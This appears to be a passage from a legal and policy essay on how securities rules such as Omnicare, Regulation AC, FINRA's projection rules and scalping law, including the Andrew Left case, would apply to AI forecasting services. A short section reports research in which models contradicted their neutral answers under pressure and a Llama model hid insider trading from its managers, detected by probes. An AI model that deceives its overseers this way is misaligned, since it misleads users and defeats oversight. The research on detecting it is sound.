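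Anyone who gives an opinion also affirms that she holds it, so an insincere opinion is a false statement. A sincere opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. Posner (2015) repeats the Court's example of a manufacturer that says it believes its televisions have the highest resolution because it uses a patented technology that competitors lack. If it has no such technology, it has made a false statement, even if it sincerely believes its televisions have the highest resolution.

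The Court also recognised that a sincere opinion can mislead through what it omits. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume it has made some reasonable enquiry. They would be misled if it had never asked a lawyer, or if it knew the government disagreed. But a company needn't report every doubt. In Kagan's example, it can stay silent about one junior lawyer who disagreed with six senior colleagues.

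This reasoning applies to a system that combines many runs of a model. Suppose 19 of 20 runs put a company's chance of default near 60%, and one puts it at 10%. The provider could publish the average without mentioning the outlier, as in the junior lawyer example. If ten runs say 30% and ten say 90%, the average is 60%, but no run produced a figure near it, and a reader would want to know that. As in the television example, a chatbot may also say that it based its forecast on a company's latest accounts when it never opened them.

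Section 11 applies only to registration statements. Published research usually falls under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud. Under that rule, an investor must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or acted recklessly. Several appeals courts have applied the Omnicare reasoning to Rule 10b-5 cases. Knowledge would be hard to prove against an AI provider, because its employees never see most of its answers.

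### The safe harbour for companies

Congress gave companies further protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its safe harbour blocks private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts. A company qualifies if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Congress hoped companies would say more about their prospects if they were less afraid of lawsuits.

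The safe harbour covers companies that report regularly to the SEC, people who speak for them, outside reviewers they hire, and underwriters who pass on their information. It excludes IPOs and does not stop the SEC from bringing its own cases. It also does not cover an independent analyst or an AI provider who makes a forecast about somebody else's company. If a listed airline uses an AI system to forecast its own revenue, the airline can claim the safe harbour, but a provider that publishes the same figure cannot.

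Courts have also developed the "bespeaks caution" defence, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. LexBlog expected both defences to matter more after Omnicare. The court-made defence does not depend on who is speaking, so an AI provider could try to use it. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would probably be too vague to qualify.

Extending the 1995 safe harbour to AI providers might discourage them from refusing financial questions, but it would also protect them too easily. A company has to work out its own risks to write a useful warning, whereas a model can add a tailored warning to every answer with almost no effort. Readers would soon skip these warnings. A better condition for protection would be evidence that the provider had tested the system on similar questions.

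### What analysts certify

E-mails showed that Henry Blodget privately despised shares his firm was recommending. In 2003 the SEC responded to cases like his with Regulation Analyst Certification, or Regulation AC. An analyst at a brokerage must certify in each report that it accurately reflects her personal views of the securities, and state whether any part of her pay was, is or will be related to its specific recommendations or views. If so, the report must disclose the source, amount and purpose of the payment and warn that it may have influenced her. Firms keep similar certifications for television interviews and other public appearances.

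The certificates use much the same wording in every report, and they matter mostly when evidence contradicts one. In 2016 the SEC settled a case against Charles Grom, a Deutsche Bank analyst who had certified a "buy" rating on the retailer Big Lots but had told colleagues that he held back from downgrading it to protect his relationship with its managers. He paid $100,000 and accepted a one-year suspension, without admitting or denying the findings.

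Regulation AC defines a research analyst as a natural person, so a model cannot certify anything, and an employee of the provider would have to sign instead. The statement she could honestly sign depends on whether the system's "view" means its answer to one prompt, its typical answer when people reword the question, or something that researchers can detect inside the model.

### Testing what a model's view is

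An employee could certify that the system gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. But this would show only that nobody altered the answer afterwards, and another run might have given a different one.

Answers to related questions are more informative. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked AI forecasters logically linked questions and calculated how much a trader could win for certain from the contradictions. Suppose a system gives a bank a 30% chance of failing this month and, asked separately, an 80% chance of surviving. A trader could sell the system two bets, one paying $1 if the bank fails and the other paying $1 if it survives, for 30 cents and 80 cents respectively. She would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

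The team found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the events had happened. A consistency check could therefore give an early indication of quality for long-range forecasts such as FutureSearch's about colds in 2040. It is weak evidence by itself, because a system that always answers 50% gives consistent answers to a question and its opposite. Betley and colleagues' swap test also checks consistency, and some Claude models failed it.

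Rewording a prompt can also expose something close to insincerity. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first asked models neutral questions to see how they would answer without pressure. They then gave the models a reason to say something else, such as instructions to protect a client's image, and checked whether the new answers contradicted the neutral ones. Leading models often contradicted themselves under this pressure, and larger models were more accurate but no more honest. An investigator could make the same comparison with a financial chatbot. The neutral answer would correspond to Grom's remarks to his colleagues, and the answer under the operator's instructions would correspond to his report.

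Researchers can also look for a model's view with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity while it processes text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy on average, depending on the model. Half the sentences were false, so guessing would have scored 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes could fail when the sentences were simply negated with "not". The probes may have learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

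Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. A probe set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations caught 95% to 99% of a Llama model's deceptive responses in their tests, including one in which the model hid insider trading from its managers. The team still considered the method too weak to be a robust defence. It also detects deception in general, not the probability that a model "really" assigns to an event, so an inspector could not yet use a probe to find that a system's internal estimate is 60% when it publishes 69%.

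That gap can have a legitimate reason. Bridgewater's engineers push their system's probabilities away from 50% because the raw figures are too cautious. A human analyst who believed 60% and published 69% would be making a false certification. But the AI system's adjusted number is usually more accurate, so a rule requiring it to publish the raw figure would make its forecasts worse.

The employee could instead certify the process. She would state which version of the system produced the forecast, what adjustments followed, and that nobody had changed the result or the model's instructions to serve the company's commercial interests. She could attach the average change in the forecast when testers reword questions or swap company names. The statement about pay would cover any reward in training that depended on revenue. An inspector could check each of these against records, which nobody can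 do with an analyst's private belief. But a company could faithfully follow a poor process and truthfully certify it, so readers would also want to know how accurate its forecasts had been.

### What firms must publish about past calls

FINRA's Rule 2241 gives investors some of this history. A brokerage must explain what each of its ratings means. It must also disclose the percentages of its ratings that are buy, hold and sell, and the percentage of companies in each group that recently paid it for investment banking. Once it has rated a stock for a year, its reports on that stock must include a chart of up to three years of daily closing prices, marked where the firm changed its rating or price target.

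The chart shows whether the price rose after an upgrade, but a reader can't easily judge the analyst's skill from it, because a buy recommendation looks good in a rising market and each chart covers only one company. The rule does not require the firm to add up its results across companies.

The SEC requires more of registered credit rating agencies, which must publish free performance tables for periods of one, three and ten years. For each grade, the tables show what percentage of the ratings at the start of the period stayed the same, moved to another grade, ended in default, ended because the borrower repaid, or were withdrawn by the agency. Without a column for withdrawals, an agency could make its record look better by withdrawing a shaky borrower's rating just before the borrower defaulted. Agencies must also publish the histories of individual ratings, after a delay of one or two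 years.

### The ban on projected returns

Brokerages have faced stricter rules on describing future performance than past performance. FINRA's Rule 2210 has barred their communications from predicting or projecting investment performance. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) explains that the ban protects investors who may not understand the risks and limits of projections. Among the exceptions, a firm could offer a calculator that shows what savings would grow to at an assumed rate, and could publish an analyst's price target if the target had a reasonable basis and the report disclosed the method and risks. As Gayed points out in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (2026), an analyst could write that a share was worth $140, but a broker generally couldn't write that a fund aimed to earn 8% a year.

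An older exception is the closest parallel to AI forecasting. Since 2004, brokerages have been allowed to offer interactive tools that calculate the likelihood of investment outcomes, such as reaching a savings goal. The brokerages must describe the method and its limitations, and warn that results may vary with each use and over time, a warning that also suits language models.

FINRA first sought comments on a wider exception in 2017. SEC staff approved a version for specified sophisticated investors in July 2024, but the Commission suspended the approval a week later to review it. FINRA filed a broader proposal in February 2026, partly because investment advisers, who follow a separate SEC rule, could already show projections to suitable clients. FINRA removed several safeguards from the proposal in June, and the SEC approved the weaker version on 15 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 February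 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*.

| Condition for showing a projection or target return | February 2026 proposal | Approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies to match it to the intended audience | Required | Required |
| Enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations | Required | Required |
| Reasonable basis for the assumptions | Express duty | Left to general standards |
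| Records | Evidence supporting the assumptions | Source of the projection |
| Whether the figure is net of expected fees and expenses | Express disclosure | Left to general standards |
| Why actual results might differ | Express disclosure | Left to general standards |

FINRA's *Response to Comments* (2026) argues that the deleted duties were unnecessary. Brokerages' communications must already be fair and balanced and give a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and FINRA could not think of a projection that lacked a reasonable basis but met those standards. It also called the two disclosures too narrow, because a fair presentation might require different ones. Brokerages had complained that they often pass on projections from fund managers without seeing the underlying data. FINRA does not generally expect them to verify every assumption, but they must evaluate the source and whether the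 available information supports the projection. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund companies, strongly supported the amended proposal.

PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, replied that if the duties were redundant, keeping them would not burden firms. It also noted that FINRA expressly requires a reasonable basis for price targets and recommendations, on top of the same general standards. PIABA has the better argument. Industry groups called the requirement both duplicative and burdensome, but if it added work, it required something firms were not already doing. The third-party problem was real, but FINRA could have addressed it by relaxing the duty for projections that a broker merely passes on.

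The change in record-keeping matters most for AI. A record of a projection's source might contain little more than the name of the model and its provider, while a record supporting its assumptions would have to include the model version, the prompt, the articles the system read and the adjustments made to its answer. An investigator would need those details to learn why a projection failed, and could not recover them by running the same prompt a year later on a newer model.

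The rule still generally bars projections aimed at a mass audience, because a firm cannot form any expectation about such an audience's finances and goals. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that state securities regulators asked FINRA to require policies ensuring that retail recipients had the expertise and resources to understand projections. They also wanted brokers to show projections to retail investors only alongside a recommendation, which would oblige the broker to act in the customer's best interest. FINRA declined to add that limit. It says it intends projections only for investors with the expertise and resources to analyse them, though the approved text does not restrict them to institutions.

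A chatbot complicates the reasoning about mass audiences. It may serve millions of people, yet one user may have just typed in her salary, debts and retirement date. A broker's chatbot could therefore tailor a projection to her finances more closely than a brochure could. But those details don't show that she understands the projection's assumptions, and a fluent personal answer may make her trust it more. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, by Almazora (2026), notes that the SEC fined five advisory firms in 2024 for lacking the required policies on who could see hypothetical returns. Firms that struggled to control who saw returns on a web page would find it harder to control who sees a chatbot's projections.

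The ban covers projections of investment performance, so it would not stop a broker's system from forecasting an interest-rate cut. It also does not apply to a general chatbot's developer, which is not a brokerage.

### A public record for an AI forecaster

A useful public record would combine parts of these rules. Someone other than the provider would set the questions in advance, along with the date and source for settling each answer. The provider would keep every forecast, including revisions and refusals, and record its time, model version and any later adjustment. The record would also show the market price or another public forecast from the same moment, since a system that copies the market can score well without giving readers new information. The questions would go through the product customers use, because developer versions can behave differently.

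Providers could still game an accuracy score, most simply by answering easy questions. A system that correctly gives a 99% chance to each of 100 near-certainties has an excellent expected Brier score of about 0.01 without showing any skill. Comparing systems on identical questions prevents this, as long as refusals count against them. Otherwise a system could decline questions that looked hard, much as a rating agency could withdraw an awkward rating.

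A provider could also run many versions and publish the best. Suppose 20 versions each answer their own 100 questions, always say 80%, and are right to do so. About 20 of each version's forecasts will miss, for a Brier score of 0.16. The luckiest version will typically have only about 13 misses and score 0.12. If the provider deletes the other 19 records, customers will mistake luck for skill. Marking versions doesn't help unless the provider must register each one before testing starts and keep the records of those that score poorly.

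A fairer objection is that a new version of a model has no track record. Testing it on old questions gives quick results, but the model may have learned the answers in training. Brokerages asked FINRA to allow backtested returns, which show how a strategy would have performed in the past, but FINRA declined to address them in the 2026 change. An AI provider could report backtests separately and build up a live record for the new version alongside the old one's. Customers would still have to wait months for useful evidence, and they would have none on questions about 2040.

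### When a good record hides the harm

Even a complete record of forecasts doesn't show whether a forecaster foresaw events or caused them. If one service set off runs on 100 banks by publishing a 95% chance of a run at each, and another published 20% and left depositors calm, the first would rank higher for accuracy. This would be true even if every forecast had a date, a version and a clear outcome.

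The price chart in a research report has the same weakness. When an analyst's downgrade makes a share fall, the chart shows the downgrade just before the drop, whether she found a problem or only frightened investors. The share price may later recover and reveal an overreaction, but a bank that has closed because of a run usually can't recover.

Withholding a small random share of the forecasts would be enough to expose the difference. If the service withheld ten of its 100, about two of those ten banks would fail. If each really had a 95% chance of failing without publicity, the chance of five or fewer failures would be about 1 in 16,000, so ten cases would be enough. The test assumes that no rival publishes the same warning. If the warnings are sound, depositors in the withheld group would also lose the chance to withdraw their money in time.

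Omnicare suggests another use for such a record. A depositor who reads that a bank has a 95% chance of failing will probably take it as an opinion about the bank's finances. If the provider knows that the chance would be 20% without its forecast, it has left out a fact about the basis of its opinion, and the forecast could mislead even if it is sincere and comes true. No court has settled this. A shareholder who sold because of the forecast would have to bring the claim under Rule 10b-5 and prove what the provider knew. Results from withheld forecasts would be good evidence of that knowledge, so providers have a reason not to run the test unless a regulator requires it.

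## Trading ahead of one's own forecast

In the bank example, the service that publishes a 95% chance of failure has no financial stake in the result. Suppose instead that its owner sells the bank's shares short the day before publication. The forecast is still sincere and still comes true, but now the owner profits from the run. Securities law has several rules against profiting from advance knowledge of something that will move a price. The rules are easy to confuse because the trades they cover look alike, but they protect different people.

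### Front-running, trading ahead and scalping

A broker front-runs when it trades for itself before carrying out a customer's order. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares at around $50, and the broker knows that the order will push the price to about $50.50. If the broker first buys 10,000 shares for itself, it can sell them at the higher price and make about $5,000, while the fund pays more for its shares. FINRA's Rule 5320 generally forbids a firm to trade ahead of a customer's order unless it gives the customer the same or a better price.

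Under FINRA's Rule 5280, a brokerage may not build, cut or close a position based on non-public advance knowledge of a research report's content or timing. It must also restrict what its research staff can tell its traders. The rule applies even if the report is accurate, and disclosing the trade does not exempt the firm.

FINRA's rules do not apply to journalists, but the information a journalist trades on can belong to the employer. *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) concerned R. Foster Winans, who co-wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column that often moved share prices and told two brokers what upcoming columns would contain. Over four months the brokers traded on about 27 columns and made roughly $690,000. The trial court did not find that Winans had slanted any column to help them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his convictions for mail and wire fraud because he had taken confidential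 information that belonged to the *Journal*. It split evenly on securities fraud, which left those convictions in place too. The appeals court had remarked that the newspaper might lawfully have traded on its own columns.

Scalping, or trading on the price change that one's own recommendation causes, wrongs the readers. The publisher in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) sent a newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them as long-term investments, and sold them at a profit within days, after the price had risen. The publisher said its advice was honest, but the Supreme Court replied that an adviser who trades this way may, even unconsciously, choose shares for how the market will react to the recommendation rather than for their long-run prospects. The Court held that, to obtain an order requiring the publisher to disclose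 the practice, the SEC did not have to prove that it intended to hurt anyone.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation treats scalping as market manipulation. A person scalps by taking a position in a security, giving an opinion on it or its issuer in the media, and profiting from the effect on the price, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest when giving the opinion. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2022 that knowledge of a forthcoming press article about a market rumour can be inside information.

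### Trading before analysts publish

Some investors appear to trade before research comes out. Irvine, Lipson and Puckett (2007), in *Tipping*, found that institutions bought unusually heavily from about five days before analysts published their first buy recommendation on a company. Christophe, Ferri and Hsieh (2010), in *Informed Trading Before Analyst Downgrades*, studied 670 downgrades of Nasdaq shares in 2000 and 2001. They found that short selling was abnormally high in the three days before the announcement, and highest before the downgrades that lowered prices most.

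Short sellers could have seen the same problems as the analysts and acted faster, but Christophe and colleagues thought leaks explained the pattern better. Neither study's data included conversations between analysts and traders. This makes Rule 5280 harder to enforce, because a firm's traders can say they reached the same view independently.

### The Andrew Left case

The most important recent case is that of Andrew Left, who ran Citron Research, a website and Twitter account where he published his own research telling investors that companies were overvalued or, less often, undervalued. He had a large following, partly because of his warnings about the Chinese property company Evergrande and the drug maker Valeant, which Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) calls prescient.

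Prosecutors accused him of using the same scheme to trade in many companies between 2018 and 2023. They said he took a position, often using options that expired within days, published a dramatic claim with a target price, and got out within hours or minutes. The details in the table come from the Justice Department's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026). The jury later acquitted him over trades in four companies. Prosecutors did not name the four in their announcement, so the table may include some of those trades.

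| Company and date | What Left told readers | Price at the time | What he then did | Alleged profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2018 | Citron is "long" for this quarter | $266 | Sold 81% by the next day's close | $6.6 million |
| Nvidia, November 2018 | It will reach $165 before $120 | $144 | Sold everything within two hours, at $150–153 | $930,000 |
| Twitter, December 2018 | Target of $20 | $31 | Closed everything within one trading day, at $27–31 | $2 million |
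| Facebook, December 2018 | Target of $160 | $129 | Sold 89% within six hours | $680,000 |
| American Airlines, June 2020 | It will fall back to $10 | $20 | Closed everything within 45 minutes | $340,000 |
| Palantir, November 2020 | Target of $20 by the end of the year | $31 | Closed everything by the next trading day | $800,000 |

His standing orders revealed more than the speed of his trades, because they showed what he planned before he published. In December 2020 he announced a $60 target for XL Fleet, an electric vehicle company then trading at about $25, four minutes after placing an order to sell shares if the price reached $27.50. In April 2020 he said Novavax would fall to $15, six minutes after placing an order that would in effect close his position at about $19.

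Prosecutors also had messages in which he told one fund manager that he had "a hot voice" in cannabis and that they could "destroy" Cronos, a cannabis company. He published a price target of $3.50 when Cronos shares were at $11.50, and had closed 61% of his short position by the end of that day. That evening a CNBC host asked whether he was still as short as he had been in the morning, and he said he had covered only a "small size". The next day he wrote that trading against Cronos's individual shareholders was like taking candy from a baby. The indictment also says that he gave hedge funds advance notice of his reports in exchange for a share of their profits, and hid the payments with false invoices.

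Left testified that he believed everything he had published, and that no law set how long he had to hold a position after commenting on it. On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts, one for the overall scheme and 12 for trades in particular companies. Prosecutors had dropped a further charge, of lying to investigators, just before the trial. The jury received an outdated verdict form that still included it, and Left's lawyer asked for a mistrial. The Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* reports that he made at least $21 million in profit from the scheme.

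### What the jury punished

The prosecution of Andrew Left focused on his hidden trading and did not depend on showing that Citron's research was false. According to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, it was the first successful criminal case of this kind against an activist short seller. Regulators had gone on to pursue some of the companies Left attacked.

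Left's reports carried a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he knew he *would* trade and should have said so. On this theory, "Citron buys Nvidia" was a half-truth, because it was true when he wrote it but left out his plan to sell the same morning. The government relied on *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023), in which a New York federal court held that someone who publicly recommends shares must tell the whole truth, including a present intention to trade the other way. The jury asked for more information about the disclaimer during deliberations.

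Left argued that the government was compelling speech, which the First Amendment restricts. He also argued that readers had lost nothing the fraud laws protect, since they received the shares they paid for. The trial court rejected both arguments. In Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects to the jury instruction on half-truths. He says the instruction borrowed from the *Omnicare* decision, which concerned a company's registration statement, although Citron had filed no such statement and owed its Twitter followers no duty of loyalty.

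That objection may matter on appeal, but it is less persuasive as a complaint about fairness. Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading half-truths applies to anyone who speaks in connection with a securities trade. Left also chose to talk about his positions, and he gave a television interviewer a false answer about one. A commentator who never mentioned her trades would have a much better defence.

### Whether short sellers will go quiet

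Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". If he is right, investors will lose some warnings about frauds that bank analysts have little incentive to expose. In *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*, Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026) think it is too early to tell whether the verdict will silence short sellers.

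So far, short sellers have mainly changed their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to start covering "a substantial majority" of its position when it published. It has added "possibly all", and Block calls the new wording the Left Disclosure. Kerrisdale Capital, another short seller, told readers after the indictment to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of a company's shares just before publication and would buy lots of them back immediately afterwards. These firms are still publishing, which suggests that they can comply with the verdict by adding a sentence to their disclaimers.

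This disclosure may reduce what a short seller earns from each report, though, because fewer readers will sell if they expect her to close her position within the hour. That would discourage people who exaggerate for a quick price move, but it would also cut the income of people who spend months investigating a real fraud. Some investors in short-selling funds are waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to continue. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter writer who watched most of the trial, thinks the government dislikes quick exits in themselves. If he is right, better disclaimers will protect short sellers less than the industry hopes.

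Joshua Mitts's *Short and Distort* (2020) provides evidence of the harm that the prosecution was meant to stop. The paper examines 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies. Prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply, which suggests that many of the claims were wrong or overstated. Mitts thinks authors get away with this because they can drop a discredited pseudonym and adopt a new one. Left used his own name and had a reputation to lose, so his case shows that reputation doesn't always prevent the practice.

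The judge set Left's sentencing for 31 August 2026. The scheme count carries a maximum of 25 years in prison. Left has said he will appeal, which he can do only after sentencing. Other courts have also taken scalping seriously. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived charges against a group of traders over misleading social media posts about their trading. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* reports that a judge in New York refused to reopen a $2.5 million case.

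### When the forecaster shorts the bank

Suppose shares in the bank the owner shorted will be worth $50 if it survives the month and nothing if it fails. With a 20% chance of failure, they should trade at about $40. If the service publishes a 95% chance of failure, depositors run and the shares are worth about $2.50. An owner who has shorted a million shares at $40 can expect to make $37.5 million by publishing 95%, and nothing by publishing 20%. Either forecast would be correct once published. The accuracy score already gave the service a reason to publish the forecast that causes a run, and the short position adds a large financial one.

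The theory behind Left's conviction fits this case poorly. He gave himself away by trading against his own forecasts, but the owner doesn't need to do that. Her forecast makes the price collapse and stay down, so she can hold her position until the bank closes, and her trades are consistent with her public statement throughout.

The other precedents don't settle the question either. *Carpenter* protects an employer from its staff, but here the employer is trading. If one of her engineers had shorted the bank, he would be in the same situation as Winans. *Capital Gains* would require the owner to disclose her position only if the law counts her service as an investment adviser. Under Rule 10b-5, a court would have to decide whether "95%" misleads readers when its publisher has a large bet on the outcome. Many readers would want to know about the bet, but failing to disclose a position is harder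 to punish than making a false statement about it.

EU law applies to her more directly. She has taken a position, voiced an opinion about the issuer and profited from the effect on the price, which breaks the law unless she discloses the conflict. Even if she discloses it, the bank may still fail, and depositors might even treat her short position as further evidence that the forecast is serious.

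A long position would have the opposite effect. An owner holding a million of the bank's shares would lose $37.5 million by publishing 95%, so she would prefer to publish 20% and keep depositors calm. But she would have the same incentive if the bank were already insolvent. Requiring forecasters to invest in what they write about would therefore reduce needless runs but also suppress warnings.

### AI forecasters that trade

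Some AI forecasting companies already trade. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. FutureSearch, whose system anyone can pay to use, reported beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed to be little affected by general rises or falls in share prices. Other systems, including Bridgewater's and Samaya's, serve traders.

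These profits show that the systems are useful for trading, but they are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch chief executive Dan Schwarz says most AI systems making money on Polymarket aren't predicting the future any better than other people. He says they earn small margins by quoting prices to buyers and sellers, exploit price differences, or react to news first. Preseen's founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his success with larger sums because the easy money on Kalshi was limited and his system had taken it.

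In a market where a few thousand dollars removes a mispricing, a popular forecast can easily move the price. A company that sells forecasts to the public and also trades in such a market has the same opportunity as Left, and it can forecast thousands of questions a week.

FutureSearch is more open than the law requires. It lists its hundreds of trades on its website, and it trades about once a week on heavily traded markets, mostly about geopolitics. In August 2025 it published stock rankings, with part of the list behind a paywall. Schwarz says the portfolio looked extremely good ten months later, but that this mostly shows the method worked when the rankings came out. None of this resembles Left's conduct, and nobody has accused the company of scalping, but its customers can check its trades only because it chose to publish them.

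### What users' questions reveal

A provider can also learn something valuable before it publishes anything. Suppose that on a Sunday night the number of people asking a chatbot whether their bank is safe rises tenfold. None of them has withdrawn any money yet. Only the provider knows that a run may start on Monday morning.

The questions people type into a chatbot probably have trading value. In *In Search of Attention* (2011), Da, Engelberg and Gao found that when Google searches for a company's share symbol increased, its share price tended to rise over the next two weeks and fall back within a year. A chatbot question is usually more detailed than a search. A fund manager may paste in her whole argument for buying a company's shares, and a finance director may ask how regulators would react to a merger that he hasn't announced.

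Rule 5320 protects customers' orders, so it would not cover a provider that trades on customers' questions, though the practice resembles front-running. The better precedent is *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), about a lawyer who made more than $4 million by trading on a takeover that a client of his firm was planning. The Supreme Court held that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A provider that had promised to keep a business customer's questions confidential could therefore break the law by trading on them.

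The same decision leaves a large gap, because a trader who first tells the source that he plans to trade has deceived nobody, at least under Rule 10b-5. A provider could make that disclosure in its terms of service, which few users read. Large customers can refuse such terms, but individuals usually can't. It is also unclear whether a provider owes any duty of confidence to a person who uses a free chatbot.

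Companies can misuse customer data for reasons other than trading. In 2013 Goldman Sachs complained that Bloomberg journalists could see when clients had last logged in to Bloomberg's financial terminals and which kinds of function they had used. Bloomberg cut off the journalists' access. A similar remedy for an AI provider would keep its query logs away from anyone who trades or advises traders, record who opens them, and let an auditor compare that record with the firm's trades. This barrier is easier to build than one that keeps a forecast from the trading desk, because the logs are stored in a known place.

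### Bets on inside knowledge

Staff at AI companies have information they can profit from directly on prediction markets. Traders can bet on when a company will release its next model and on which company will have the best-rated model at the end of a month. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The employee allegedly did much the same as Winans, but bet on events instead of shares.

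In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts, which typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. Its Rule 180.1, modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, bans deception, including half-truths, and bans trading on inside information in breach of a duty. The rule would cover an employee who bets on a secret release date. It could also cover a forecaster who says she is holding a contract while she is selling it.

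Commodity law is more permissive than securities law in that it has always allowed businesses to trade on knowledge of their own plans. A grain company, for example, needs to protect itself against price changes before it makes a large purchase. That reasoning fits poorly when an AI company bets on its own release date, because the company sets the date. Exchanges can prohibit such bets in their own rules. Kalshi bans trading by people who have inside information about an event or can influence it, and in February 2026 it announced that it had fined and suspended a video editor who worked for the YouTuber MrBeast. In March 2026 the CFTC asked for public comment on new rules for prediction markets.

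These rules are even harder to apply to reflexive forecasts, which can change the outcomes they predict. The rules single out people who can influence an outcome, such as a candidate betting on her own election, but a widely followed forecaster can also do so by publishing. An exchange that read its rule literally would have to exclude any forecasting service that became popular enough, and would need some way to measure when that had happened.

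### Bans, disclosure and delays for a continuous service

The rules on analysts' reports depend on the publication date. The firm can't trade on what it knows before that date, and it discloses its position as of that date. An AI service may answer questions about the same bank every few seconds, so there is no distinct period before publication in which to bar trading.

A ban on trading a bank's securities would therefore become permanent if customers often asked about that bank, which for a large chatbot means nearly every listed bank. A company that only sells forecasts would lose little, but a hedge fund would probably stop offering forecasts to the public rather than give up trading. An information barrier is no substitute for a ban, because traders don't need to see a draft forecast if they can ask the same model themselves.

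A narrower ban could apply only when the provider knows something its users can't find out. When the provider installs a new version of the system, many answers change at once. Suppose engineers testing next Tuesday's version see the bank's chance of failure rise from 29% to 31%, which is enough to start a run. They now have advance knowledge, like a broker with an unpublished downgrade. The ban would cover trading in the days before an update, in securities and event contracts on which the new version's answers differ substantially from the old one's.

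Disclosure could work better for an AI service than it did for Left. The service could attach its owner's current position to each answer, which a printed report can't do. If the owner trades automatically, she could also publish the rule that decides when to sell. An inspector could compare that rule with the code, whereas prosecutors had to infer Left's intentions from his orders and messages. But competitors would copy or exploit a published rule. Readers who know the owner's position may also not discount the answer enough, as in the jar experiment.

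A delay would require the forecaster to keep her position for some time after publishing. US law doesn't set one, and Left asked the SEC in 2025 to say how long a commentator must wait, according to *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation* (Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues, 2026). In the Nvidia trade, the shares were at about $144 when Left tweeted, closed at $154 that day and were back at $144 the next day. If he had been required to hold for a day, he would have made nothing on ordinary shares, and his short-dated options would probably have lost value.

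A one-day wait before closing a position would expose even a truthful short seller to a day of unrelated news. Block describes covering quickly as risk management, and small firms may not be able to bear the risk of waiting. For a service that publishes continuously, a waiting period that restarted with every answer would never end, so it would have to start only when the published figure moved by more than a set amount, say five points. The right length would depend on the market. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that traded Bitcoin in the first 300 seconds after breaking news. A ten-minute delay would have ended that strategy but would hardly affect a fund that keeps its positions for months.

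Making the owner wait before trading wouldn't help the bank's depositors. A delay removes the profit from a price move that reverses, but the price is unlikely to recover if the bank has closed. Of the three measures, only a ban on betting against the bank would remove the owner's reason to prefer a run, and it would have no effect on a service whose owner had made no such bet.

### Money at stake as a reason to be right

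The argument against all these restrictions is that a forecaster with her own money at risk has more reason to be right. Bank analysts who risked nothing recommended shares they privately despised. Short sellers spend months reading accounts because they can profit from what they find. Investors also value knowing that a forecaster has money at risk. Even prosecutors said Left's scheme worked only if investors thought he was betting his own money on his views, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*.

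Whether the argument holds depends on when the forecaster gets paid. Suppose an event contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, and she believes the chance is 42%. If she buys one and holds it until it settles, she can expect to make two cents, and she profits only if her belief is better than the market's. If instead she buys one, publishes a forecast of 70%, and sells when her readers have pushed the price to 55 cents, she makes 15 cents whatever she believes. Left was in the second position. His Nvidia profit depended on the shares reaching $150 that morning, not on whether they ever reached $165.

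So a rule that favoured forecasters who hold to settlement would keep most of the benefit. It would work well for events that the forecast can't affect much, such as next month's inflation figure, but not in the bank example, where the owner holds to the end and profits because her forecast caused the bank to fail.

The argument is weaker for AI systems than for people. When founders propose markets in which AI systems bet against one another, Schwarz usually tells them that this is a very inefficient way to produce a forecast. People need the prospect of profit before they will do the research, but an AI will do it equally well whether or not money is involved. The company behind the AI does respond to money, since trading profits can pay for better data and more computing power, but it can also earn that money from subscriptions, which don't depend on moving a price.

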